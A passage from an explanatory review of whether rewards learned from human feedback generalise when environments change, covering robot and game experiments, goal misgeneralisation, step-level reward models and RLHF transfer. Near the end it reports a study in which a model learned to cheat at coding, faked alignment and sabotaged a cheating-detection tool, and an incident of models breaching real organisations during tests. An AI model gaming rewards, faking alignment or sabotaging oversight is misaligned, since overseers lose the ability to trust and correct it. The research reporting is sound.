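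More comparisons of the same kind helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with the full set. They hardly helped with scratching, where success never rose above about 1%. The reward model's inputs contained enough information to tell whether the robot had scratched the itch, but the model did not learn to combine them. Performance rose sharply when the researchers added an input that directly recorded a successful scratch. The reaching arm's performance rose when they removed inputs that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speed.

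Tien and colleagues also tried a judge who followed the Bradley-Terry formula and therefore picked the worse run in just under 3% of pairs. In theory, such mistakes show how far apart two runs are. Here they led to much worse policies, even though accuracy on the test comparisons was at least as high as before. The theory assumes unlimited data, and tens of thousands of comparisons were evidently too few for the benefit to appear.

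Reward misidentification does not always occur. On Half-Cheetah, the two-legged runner, reward models trained on the two larger sets of comparisons scored an expert policy about as high as, or higher than, the policies trained with those models. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the true reward being simple, since it depends almost entirely on forward speed.

Two remedies failed. The first penalised the agent for behaviour unlike the training data. A separate network estimated how unusual the behaviour was, but the agent exploited that network's errors too, so the results got worse. The second was to keep comparing new behaviour throughout training, which had fixed the one-sided Pong player in 2017. In each of 50 rounds, the program compared ten new runs with one another and with the old ones, and then the reward model and the policy trained a little further. Test error stayed very low,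 but the policy still performed poorly. The researchers call this test preliminary, but it suggests that new comparisons may not always correct a self-induced shift.

### Training a second agent on the same reward

A family that replaces its robot may want to train the new one on the old reward model. This kind of reuse failed badly in the Atari experiment with a frozen reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied such reuse more systematically in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They called the agent that trained alongside the reward model the sampler, because it supplied the clips for comparison. They then froze the reward model, used it to train a new agent, the relearner, from scratch, and scored both agents by the true reward.

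Their main experiment used Half-Cheetah and a synthetic judge. They varied how much the sampler practised during reward learning, from 1 million to 8 million steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. For each amount of practice, they ran the whole procedure ten times and trained five relearners on each reward model, making 50 relearners. More practice gave better samplers but worse relearners.

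The clips suggest an explanation. In one of the runs with 8 million steps, nearly all the clips showed a sampler that already ran well, while in a run with 1 million steps, they showed a mix of good and bad running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model from the longer run had learned to rank good running against slightly better running and had little information about anything else. That was enough for the sampler, which could already run. A relearner starts by flailing, so it needs a reward that can tell which flailing is slightly closer to running.

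This is also why the failure doesn't show up in joint training. The reward model only has to be accurate about the sampler's current behavior, and the sampler retains what it learned from earlier versions of the reward model. The sampler's good final score depends on all of those versions, but the relearner gets only the last one.

A second experiment isolated a different cause. An agent on a grid gets reward for staying in one of two rooms connected by a small doorway. Samplers usually stayed in the rewarded room, so the comparisons contained little about the other one, and a single reward model sometimes assigned a very high reward to some spot there. The sampler never found that spot, but the researchers calculated the relearner's policy directly from the rewards of all the cells, so a high enough false reward anywhere would attract the relearner. Some relearners did much better than their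 samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler, because the models made their errors in different places and averaging lowered the false high rewards.

These are small experiments with simple rewards, and the effect of extra practice did not appear on the grids. But the same gap between samplers and relearners occurs with other kinds of reward learning. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) used AIRL, which learns a reward from demonstrations, in a maze where a ball has to get around a wall. An agent trained on the true reward had an average return of −5.2. The policies trained together with AIRL's two versions of the reward did about as well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1, but new agents trained on the same rewards got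 −27.3 and −30.7.

If people only want the existing robot to keep working in the same kitchen, they don't need to worry about this, because they can keep the policy and discard the reward model. But if something changes and the robot has to retrain, they depend on the reward model, and the robot's good performance so far is weak evidence that the model can retrain it correctly.

### When the coin moves

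Langosco and colleagues trained agents on the true reward instead of a reward model. The agents played CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then placed it at random. This is a mild outside change, since only the starting situation differs.

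The agents still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin, though they often touched it because it tended to be in their path. Figures in a follow-up, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), imply that an agent that ignores the coin would get it in about 55% of levels. The normally trained agent beat that by only 3.6 percentage points, which might be because it was better at staying alive.

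More accurate judgements would not have helped. Suppose a perfect judge replaced the game's score by comparing clips from the training levels. The judge would prefer clips in which the character gets the coin, and in all of them the character also reaches the right-hand end. Even if the reward model learned to reward only the coin, the policy would earn the same rewards in training for going right as for going to the coin. More varied training levels did help, and agents missed the coin far less often when it was randomly placed in just 2% of the levels. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and also found that varying the coin's position in training prevented the failure.

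Langosco and colleagues also looked at what the agents had learned instead. The training algorithm uses a policy and an estimate of how much reward lies ahead. The estimate was highest when the character stood at the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the policy had matched the estimate, the character would have stopped at the wall, but it ran straight through all 114 times it got that far. So the policy had learned to go right, while training had made the estimate high at the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. An agent's value estimates could therefore mislead its designers about its goal.

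In another test, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then met a maze with a red line and a yellow gem. They went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralisation if the designers wanted lines, but success if they wanted yellow things. The training reward was correct for either goal, so it doesn't settle which behaviour was right in the new maze.

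In a third game, which is more relevant to judgements of progress, agents earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent's reward depended mainly on finding keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. Collecting keys had never itself earned reward. But a judge who looks ahead would prefer clips in which the agent picks up a key, and a reward model that treats those preferences as comparisons of partial returns would reward collecting keys directly. The agent could then have both the wrong goal and the wrong reward, and training with the reversed proportions might not correct its behaviour.

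Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know in advance. During training, it often had a partner program that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow this partner. At test time, the researchers substituted a partner that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed it just as skilfully and did far worse than a policy that moved at random, because each wrong sphere lost it points. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the same agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This loss of competence did less harm than skilfully following the wrong partner.

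Goal misgeneralisation can also happen when the agent itself changes its environment. In another of their examples, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While the agent was bad at chopping, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at it, it cleared the forest and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to chop less. The reward was correct throughout and the agent never stopped learning, but it learned too late to prevent the damage.

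None of this shows how common the failure is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it, though the agent that follows its partner came from other researchers' work. Variety in training is the best-supported remedy, but it requires knowing what to vary. In the 2023 follow-up, the agent instead kept learning in the changed levels without receiving any rewards there. It got the coin in 71.7% of 50,000 new levels, a clear but incomplete improvement. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposed a training objective that concentrates on the situations where a policy falls furthest short of the best possible result. In principle, this would give extra weight to rare levels where going right misses the coin, but it cannot help if the training levels include no such levels.

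### Learned rewards in changed environments

An agent that keeps training after the coin has moved can learn to go to the coin if the reward is still correct. So it matters whether a reward learned from comparisons stays correct when the environment changes. Experiments that change the environment after a reward has been learned this way seem to be rare.

The clearest example is encouraging. Gleave and colleagues also learned a reward for their maze from a program's comparisons of five-step clips. They then moved the wall so that a policy from the original maze would run straight into it, and trained new agents on the old rewards in both mazes. The table gives these agents' average true return; numbers closer to zero are better.

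| Reward the new agents trained on | Original maze | Maze with the wall moved |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from comparisons | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state only | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The reward learned from comparisons worked as well after the change as before. It even appears to beat the true reward there, but probably only because the agents with the true reward had not trained to their full potential. AIRL's failure conflicts with the result of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only version succeeded in a maze of this kind. Gleave and colleagues ran an existing open-source version of AIRL with mostly standard settings, so the failure may reflect a lack of tuning, but it does suggest that the earlier success was fragile.

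The conditions were close to ideal for learning from comparisons. The judge scored clips by partial return, which in theory determines nearly everything about the reward. The settings imply roughly 500,000 comparisons, about 90 times as many as the 2017 Atari agents received. The goal was a fixed place. The experiment did not test a judge who compared decisions, who might have taught the reward model that heading for the old gap is good, as with the collapsed bridge.

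Gleave and colleagues wanted to predict such results without training any agents. Their measure, EPIC, first removes the effect of shaping from two reward functions. It then calculates the correlation ρ between them over a sample of steps and converts it into a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. The reward learned from comparisons was 0.06 to 0.10 from the true one, depending on the sample, while the AIRL rewards were 0.40 to 0.93 away. These distances, all calculated in the original maze, correctly predicted which rewards would work after the wall moved. The sample of steps matters, though. The researchers also built a reward identical to the true one except for a large false prize in a spot that agents rarely visit. With samples from a random policy or an expert, its distance was below 0.02, yet agents trained on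 it got about −30.

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, found that EPIC was a poor predictor of agents' returns for learned rewards in two other environments. To remove shaping, EPIC uses the rewards assigned to steps that cannot happen, such as an arm jumping from one position to another, and a learned reward can be arbitrary for those steps. On a version of the reaching task, with the environment unchanged, agents trained on a reward learned from comparisons got an average return of 33, against 82 for the true reward. EPIC rated that learned reward as closer to the true one than another learned reward that worked almost perfectly. Wulfe and colleagues propose an alternative measure that uses only steps that are roughly possible, and it ranked the two correctly. However, it relies on the transition dynamics staying similar, and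 some of the impossible steps it leaves out may become possible in a new environment.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, changed the environment between training and testing in three grid tasks. The agent had to cross a strip of lava to a goal, go to a particular door, or pick up a key. In about 90% of the training levels, depending on the task, the goal was in its usual place, the door was in the upper wall, or the key was yellow. At test time, these features varied freely.

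With ordinary comparisons, the average return was 3.5 on the lava task, 1.6 on the door task and 10.6 on the key task. The researchers' own method chooses the most informative run to judge next and places it in a ranking of all the runs so far, which yields many comparisons at once. It doubled the return on the lava task to 7.2 but made little difference on the other two (1.7 and 11.5). Each figure averages five runs, and the researchers call their statistical evidence "not particularly strong". The main results also compare the learning methods only with one another, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from the change.

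In CoinRun, exceptions in 2% of levels made a large difference, but in the lava experiment about 10% were exceptions and the ordinary method still did poorly. One possible reason is that the CoinRun agents got a correct reward in every level they played, while a reward model learns only from the runs that someone compares, and few of those may contain an exception.

A recent approach asks judges to give reasons for their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the judge's choices fit a preference for red as well as a preference for size. A short reason, such as "because it picks up the large box", shows that the judge chose by size.

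Their method turns the clip, the task description and the reason into lists of numbers φ, θ and ψ, and the clip's reward is the product φ·θ. It then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Training fits the judge's choices using only the reward from the first part. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the remainder to give both clips the same reward, so that colour cannot explain the choice. Hwang and colleagues tested the reward models with the colours swapped and report that, in the best cases, they were 1.5 times as accurate as earlier methods. Policies trained on these rewards did up to twice as well on new tasks.

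A judge's reasons can separate two explanations only when the judge mentions the feature that distinguishes them. With the boxes, that feature is size, which was the judge's reason for choosing the large one. The judges of the table-clearing robot would probably say "because it put the plate in the sink", and the robot can't learn from that what to do with a hearing aid.

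## Whether human feedback carries over in language models

The tests described so far mostly used simulated robots and small games, in which researchers could move a wall or a coin without changing anything else. Developers now train language models on people's judgements too, and users then give those models requests that no judge saw. The 2017 agents began by moving at random, whereas a language model has learned from a huge amount of text before anyone judges its answers. That text mentions hearing aids, for example, so they would not be new to the model even if they were missing from the judges' comparisons.

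### What counts as the environment

When a language model answers a question without any tools, the state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action adds some text. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes solving mathematics problems this way, with each line of the solution as one action. The transition dynamics are very simple because every line the model writes is added to the text, whereas a glass can slip from a robot's gripper.

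A model's transition dynamics cannot change while it is only writing an answer, but they can once something else responds to what it writes. In a conversation, the next state includes the user's reply, and two users may react differently to the same answer. If the model can search the web, run commands or send email, the next state includes whatever the connected system returns, and the model's actions have effects outside the conversation. All five kinds of change from the kitchen example are then possible. The table gives an example of each for a model that manages an office's files and email.

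| What changes | In the office |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | The model has to summarise a contract, although the judges only compared summaries of news stories |
| Transition dynamics | The delete command, which used to move files to a recycling folder, now erases them |
| Kind of object | A stranger's email contains instructions addressed to the model |
| Appearance | A familiar request arrives in another language |
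| What people want | The office now has to keep drafts that it used to throw away |

Most of the experiments below change only the starting situation, by giving the model or the reward model a different kind of question. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a command starts to have a different effect.

### Comparing whole answers and marking single steps

In the usual form of human feedback for language models, a judge reads two complete answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a single number, and training fits these numbers to the judges' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. Because the answers share a prompt, the judge doesn't have to allow for one having had a better start, as judges of the 2017 clips did. But the choice doesn't show which part of an answer led to it. If one line of a thirty-line mathematics solution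 is wrong, a preference for another solution doesn't identify that line.

People can also label each step. Training a reward model on these labels is called process supervision, and training it only on whether the final result is right is called outcome supervision. The OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on problems from MATH, a collection of difficult mathematics questions, using reward models built from GPT-4.

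Labellers read a language model's solutions one line at a time and marked each line positive, neutral or negative. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, because the researchers didn't want to bias them towards one route. In the main phase, labellers stopped at the first negative line. To join that phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions.

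The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly picked solutions with a wrong final answer but a high rating from their current reward model, since each of these had to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. The dataset is therefore not a random sample of what the model wrote. Only 14% of the solutions ended in a correct answer, although 73% of the individual steps were correct. In a smaller experiment, a similar way of choosing solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random.

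The step-level reward model estimates the probability that each line is correct, and the product of these probabilities is the score of the whole solution. A single doubtful line can therefore greatly lower the score of an otherwise good solution. Twenty lines at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.82, but if one of them falls to 0.3, the score drops to about 0.25.

Lightman and colleagues tested the reward models by having a language model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems held back from training, then having each reward model choose one solution per problem. The model trained on step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on outcomes and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the two reward models had learned from different sets of solutions. In a second experiment, the large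 step-level model replaced the human labellers, and smaller reward models learned from identical solutions with different kinds of label. The models trained on step labels still did clearly better.

The researchers then tested the reward models on questions from recent American school examinations and mathematics competitions, all newer than the language model's training data. Each reward model chose among 100 solutions. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

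| Exam | Questions | Step labels | Outcomes only | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All | 234 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

Lightman and colleagues conclude that the step-level model can tolerate a modest change in the questions. The reward model trained only on outcomes did better on MATH than taking the most common answer, which requires no reward model, but it did worse on all three AP exams. Each question in a 45-question exam is worth 2.2 percentage points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Still, the kind of feedback seems to have affected how well it carried over.

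The experiment did not train a language model to score highly. Choosing the highest-scoring of many solutions does exploit a reward model's mistakes to some extent. On the easiest problems, the outcome-only model got slightly worse as it had more solutions to choose from, because it gave some wrong ones high scores, while the step-level model did not get worse. But a policy trained against a reward model can exploit its mistakes much more thoroughly, as the robot arm did when it learned to fold itself up and spin.

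### When a correct step makes no progress

Under OpenAI's labelling instructions, a step was neutral if it was appropriate, reasonable, correct and easy to verify, and positive if it also made progress towards the solution. Rewording the question would usually be neutral.

The difference caused trouble early in the project, when labellers built solutions line by line from the model's suggestions. They often got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps, which were reasonable but made "frustratingly slow progress". But the difference hardly mattered when the finished reward model chose between solutions. Counting neutral steps as good gave 78.2%, and counting them as bad gave 77.4%. This is probably because the solutions were already complete, so none of them could keep adding true but useless steps indefinitely.

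An agent in training that earned a point for every correct line could restate the question indefinitely to collect more points, much like the robot that steps back and forth in front of the treasure. Multiplying probabilities instead slightly favours short solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* counts the method of combining scores as part of the reward function, along with thresholds and written grading criteria, and advises developers to document them all.

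Setlur and colleagues argue that a step's reward should measure progress instead of correctness, because a model may have to write something trivial, repetitive or even wrong on its way to the answer. They define progress as the change in the chance of eventually getting the answer right. To estimate that chance, they let a language model, which they call the prover, finish the solution many times from the same point, and count how often it succeeds. If Q^μ is the success rate of the prover μ after a given line, the progress made by line h is

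$$A^\mu(s_h,a_h)=Q^\mu(s_h,a_h)-Q^\mu(s_{h-1},a_{h-1})$$

This is an advantage, and it can be positive because it compares the line with what the prover would write on average rather than with the best possible line. A line that raises the success rate from 20% to 40% scores 0.2, while one that lowers it from 60% to 55% scores −0.05, even though the second solution is still more likely to succeed.

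A line that only restates the question gets no credit under this definition. When the progress of every line in a solution is added up, the intermediate success rates cancel, leaving the final rate minus the initial one, so a model cannot raise the total by padding. The same cancellation makes potential-based shaping safe.

The prover has to be of middling ability. A very good one can solve the problem from almost anywhere, so no line makes a difference to it. Suppose the prover makes K attempts and succeeds if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the prover's success rate is

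$$1-(1-p)^K$$

Suppose a line raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.2 to 0.4. A prover with 4 attempts then has a 0.87 chance of succeeding at least once, up from 0.59, a gain of 0.28. With 32 attempts, the chance rises only from 0.9992 to almost exactly 1, so the same line appears to achieve nothing. In an experiment with a small language model, 4 attempts worked better than 2 or 32. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each line with a strong prover's success rate instead of the gain in that rate, the model learned to only rephrase the question, since a strong prover could succeed after any rephrasing.

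Their own method adds the progress reward to the ordinary reward for a correct answer. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, it made two small language models about 7% more accurate on MATH and needed about a sixth as many training samples. The weaker of two provers worked better even for the stronger model, so the gain did not come from imitating a better problem-solver. The results cover only one type of problem. No people judged the steps, and the only outside information was whether each final answer was right.

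Human labels are expensive, so developers often generate step labels automatically. *LeanPRM* (2026) reports that step labels mostly come from either human annotators or the outcomes of sampled continuations. It describes Math-Shepherd, an early example of the second approach, which estimates a step's quality from how often continuations end in a correct answer.

When the environment changes, labels for correctness should stay accurate more often than labels for progress. A correct line of algebra is still correct if the model's tools change, but whether a step makes progress depends on what can happen next. Suppose a model's next step is to test every number up to a million with a short program. This greatly improves its chances of solving the problem if it can run programs, and does almost nothing if it can't. A reward model trained when programs could be run may keep rewarding the step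 when they can't, just as a robot following the old advantages kept heading for the collapsed bridge.

That is a reason to label steps for correctness wherever possible, but this labelling is hardest in the tasks most exposed to change. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that when a model acts as an agent, the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut, and developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. For example, whether the model was right to open a particular file depends on what it found there and what it did afterwards.

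### Step-level reward models outside their training domain

Lightman and colleagues said it was unknown how broadly their results would apply beyond mathematics. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 2,000 college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and each solution voted for its own answer. A plain vote counted all solutions equally, while a weighted vote counted each according to the score of its weakest step. Two reward models trained on mathematics were used to score the steps. One was Math-Shepherd, which learned from automatic labels, and the other learned from OpenAI's human labels. The table shows the accuracy of the plain vote and how many percentage points each reward model's weighting added.

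| Subject | Plain vote | Gain with automatic labels | Gain with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | 1.73 | 4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | 3.34 | 2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | 1.46 | 2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| History | 49.20 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | 0.34 |
| All except mathematics | 56.61 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

Much of the benefit carried over to physics and chemistry, which use a lot of mathematics, but it almost vanished elsewhere. In philosophy, the gain was 0.34 points, or about half a question. The weighting did hardly any harm, though. The reward models seem to have been uninformative about history and philosophy rather than misleading, at least when weighting only 16 solutions.

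Training on subjects beyond mathematics helped. Zeng and colleagues had one language model write solutions in all 14 subjects and a larger one mark the steps, then trained a new reward model on the results. In law, the new reward model improved on the plain vote by 7.9%, while the one trained on human labels in mathematics improved on it by 1.3%. The researchers checked a sample of the automatic labels and estimated that about 75% of the solutions were labelled correctly, slightly below the roughly 80% they cite for the human dataset.

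However, this depended on giving the labelling model the right answer and definitions of good and bad steps. When the researchers checked a sample of solutions that the model had marked as entirely correct, they agreed with it on 83%. When they left out both the right answer and the definitions, agreement on those solutions fell to 7%. So the method can extend feedback to a new subject if somebody already has questions with known answers, but there may be none after an unforeseen change.

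*ContextPRM* (2025) attributes the poor transfer to labels that measure correctness, which takes a different form in each subject, from symbolic derivations in the sciences to argument in the humanities. Its method trains the reward model to recognise whether the steps fit together coherently, and it reports that models trained this way on a single subject did well on others. The method makes sense for reasoning that fails because its steps don't follow from one another. It should help less when every step follows from a false premise, such as the belief that the delete command still moves files to a recycling folder.

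Even within mathematics, step-level reward models can struggle with unfamiliar problems. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) attributes this to questions harder than those in training and to steps written by a different language model, which may approach the same question differently. The ProcessBench test set covers both, with solutions by several models to problems from primary school to olympiad level. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing step-level reward models typically failed to generalise to the harder problems. They also did worse than language models that criticise a solution step by step.

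Human labels may carry over better than automatic ones. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) gives ProcessBench scores for a small reward model trained on OpenAI's human labels. This model scored 55.3 on problems from MATH, the source of those labels, and 34.2 and 41.0 on two olympiad-level sets. A version of Math-Shepherd with over four times as many parameters scored 29.5 on MATH and about 24 on the harder sets. But the model with human labels did worse on primary school problems, scoring 34.0 to Math-Shepherd's 47.9. A reward model can therefore do poorly on unfamiliar questions even when they are easy. Two Skywork reward models, one the same size as the model with human labels and one larger, also beat it on primary school problems and did worse on the rest. The reward models started from different language models,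 so the labels may not explain all of these gaps.

| Reward model | Primary school | MATH | OlympiadBench (olympiad level) | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, 1.5 billion parameters | 34.0 | 55.3 | 34.2 | 41.0 |
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 59.0 | 48.0 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |

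Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, question whether step labels are worth having outside mathematics. When they trained and tested reward models on mathematics, step labels beat outcome labels, as in earlier work. When they used the same 14 subjects as Zeng and colleagues for training and testing, the two kinds of label did about equally well. A reward model that writes out its own check of the solution, then gives one verdict on the final answer, produced the best results and helped in every subject.

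One reason is that errors in judging steps accumulate. If a reward model wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, it accepts a correct ten-step solution 82% of the time, but a correct fifty-step solution only 36% of the time. Long solutions also sometimes contain a mistake that the language model later corrects, and a method that rejects a solution at its first wrong step rejects these too. Another possible reason is the quality of the labels. People labelled the steps in mathematics, while a language model labelled them in the other subjects, so it is hard to tell whether step labels are less useful in law and medicine or whether these particular labels were poor. All the reward models were trained on the subjects they were tested on, so the results concern which labels to collect for a new subject, not how well labels from old subjects carry over.

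A newer step-level model seems to transfer better. *GPRM* (2026) reports scores of 0.71 on mathematics, 0.67 on college-level questions in many subjects, 0.65 on programming and 0.58 on graduate-level science. The test requires a reward model to rate correct answers above incorrect ones, so guessing would score about 0.5. The low science score may reflect hard questions more than poor transfer, because a much larger reward model scored 0.79 on mathematics but only 0.59 on the science questions.

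### Evidence that feedback does carry over

Judgements of whole answers have sometimes carried over well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran one of the first systematic tests, when almost all research tested such models on the kind of input they had trained on. They compared three methods on a language model with 7 billion parameters. In the first, they trained it to imitate good answers. In the second, they trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the third, they had the imitation-trained model write 16 answers, without further training, and used the reward model to choose one.

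In the first task, the models learned to summarise posts from Reddit, an online forum, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human comparisons of such summaries. The reward model agreed with human judges on 75.8% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 71.6% after the switch to news articles. People also agree with one another less often about the news summaries, which lowers the best score any reward model could get, so the switch may have made the reward model almost no worse at judging summaries.

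GPT-4, standing in for human judges, rated all three methods' summaries of news worse than their summaries of Reddit posts, by similar amounts. Choosing among 16 answers still worked best and imitation worst. The reward model, which had learned the human judges' standards, did almost as well on news as on Reddit posts, so Kirk and colleagues attribute the drop in the best-of-16 summaries to the model that wrote them.

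In the second task, the models followed written instructions. On a mildly different set of instructions, all three methods lost about the same amount of performance. On a harder set, in which each prompt contained several steps that built on one another, the model trained with human feedback held up much better than the one trained by imitation. The researchers call the results mixed after adjusting for each model's starting performance, but human feedback beat imitation on every set in absolute terms.

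It also made the models' answers less varied. The reward in this training includes a penalty for moving away from the imitating model:

$$R(x,y)=RM(x,y)-\beta\,D_{KL}$$

Here RM is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D_KL measures how far the policy's choice of words has moved from the imitating model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. The penalty limits self-induced shift by keeping the policy near the kind of answers the judges compared. When the researchers raised β, performance fell and variety fell further.

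A reward model can also train a policy on questions outside its own training data. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained a language model on two new collections of questions, using either a reward model or a fixed rule to check answers. The language model scored 39.8 and 44.0 when trained with the reward model, against 29.4 and 33.9 with the rule. This is stronger evidence than accuracy on comparisons, because the policy was trained against the reward model and still improved. But the reward model could compare each response with a reference answer, which is much easier than judging a response when nobody knows the right answer.

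How developers train a reward model also affects how well it works on inputs that differ from its training data. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trained reward models on one set of comparisons and tested them on others, including one with altered wording. The paper's method beat ordinary training by a margin several times larger than the variation between training runs. Ordinary reward models therefore respond to features of wording that different training could teach them to ignore.

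There is some theory on the optimistic side as well. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, proved a bound on the generalisation error of a policy trained with human feedback. With n training samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the data cover those features adequately. The second assumption is the one that an unforeseen change is likely to break. If no comparison involved an email with instructions from a stranger, more comparisons without one would not help.

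### Good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour in agentic tasks

Feedback that makes answers better in general may not improve everything people care about. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju took models trained on general-purpose preferences and tested them on toxicity, stereotyping, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They found that the training did not guarantee improvement and often made the models worse. A judge who chooses the more helpful of two answers may give no information about privacy, or may even prefer the answer that reveals more personal information.

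Experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, exposed a larger gap between chat and agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools to do work. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a pretrained model about ways to cheat at programming tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also misbehaved in ways that no reward had encouraged. It reasoned about malicious goals and pretended to be better aligned than it was. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12% of the time.

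The researchers then gave the model standard safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

This fits the argument about policies that behave identically in training. A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only in chat earn the same reward on chat prompts, so the safety training could not favor either one. The earlier training on coding tasks had made the second kind more likely. One measure that worked was making the safety training prompts more varied, which supports the explanation that the original prompts covered too narrow a range.

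The experiment shows that such a gap can occur but not how often it does, because the researchers deliberately supplied the information about cheating and picked tasks that were open to it. The bad behaviour also came from the rewards for coding, and human feedback only failed to remove it. In CoinRun, by contrast, goal misgeneralisation occurred even though the training reward was correct throughout. Still, developers usually train a model on several kinds of task in turn, so they would want to know whether feedback on one kind corrects faults learned from another.

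Agentic tests can also go wrong when the environment differs from what the designers believe. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had reached the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. An action that is harmless inside a sealed test can do damage when the test is connected to the outside world. These models had learned from many kinds of training signal, so the incident does not show that human feedback was the cause.

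## Ways to make feedback cover situations that have not occurred

The claim that training leaves the outcome open rests on four premises, and each suggests a remedy. People can judge behaviour that has never happened. The agent can treat its reward function as evidence of what people wanted in one environment, instead of as the goal. Designers can collect judgements in several environments. The agent can look for signs that training leaves more than one answer open, and ask when it finds them. Each remedy still depends on somebody's foresight, but at a different point.

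### Judging behaviour that has not happened

A robot that learns only from clips of its own behaviour has to break glasses before anyone can tell it not to. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a way around this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization". It trains the reward model on imagined behaviour before the agent starts work:

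1. A program records random behaviour or safe demonstrations, and a neural network learns from them to predict the next state from the current state and action. This network is a learned simulator.
2. The program uses the simulator to construct clips that should be informative to label.
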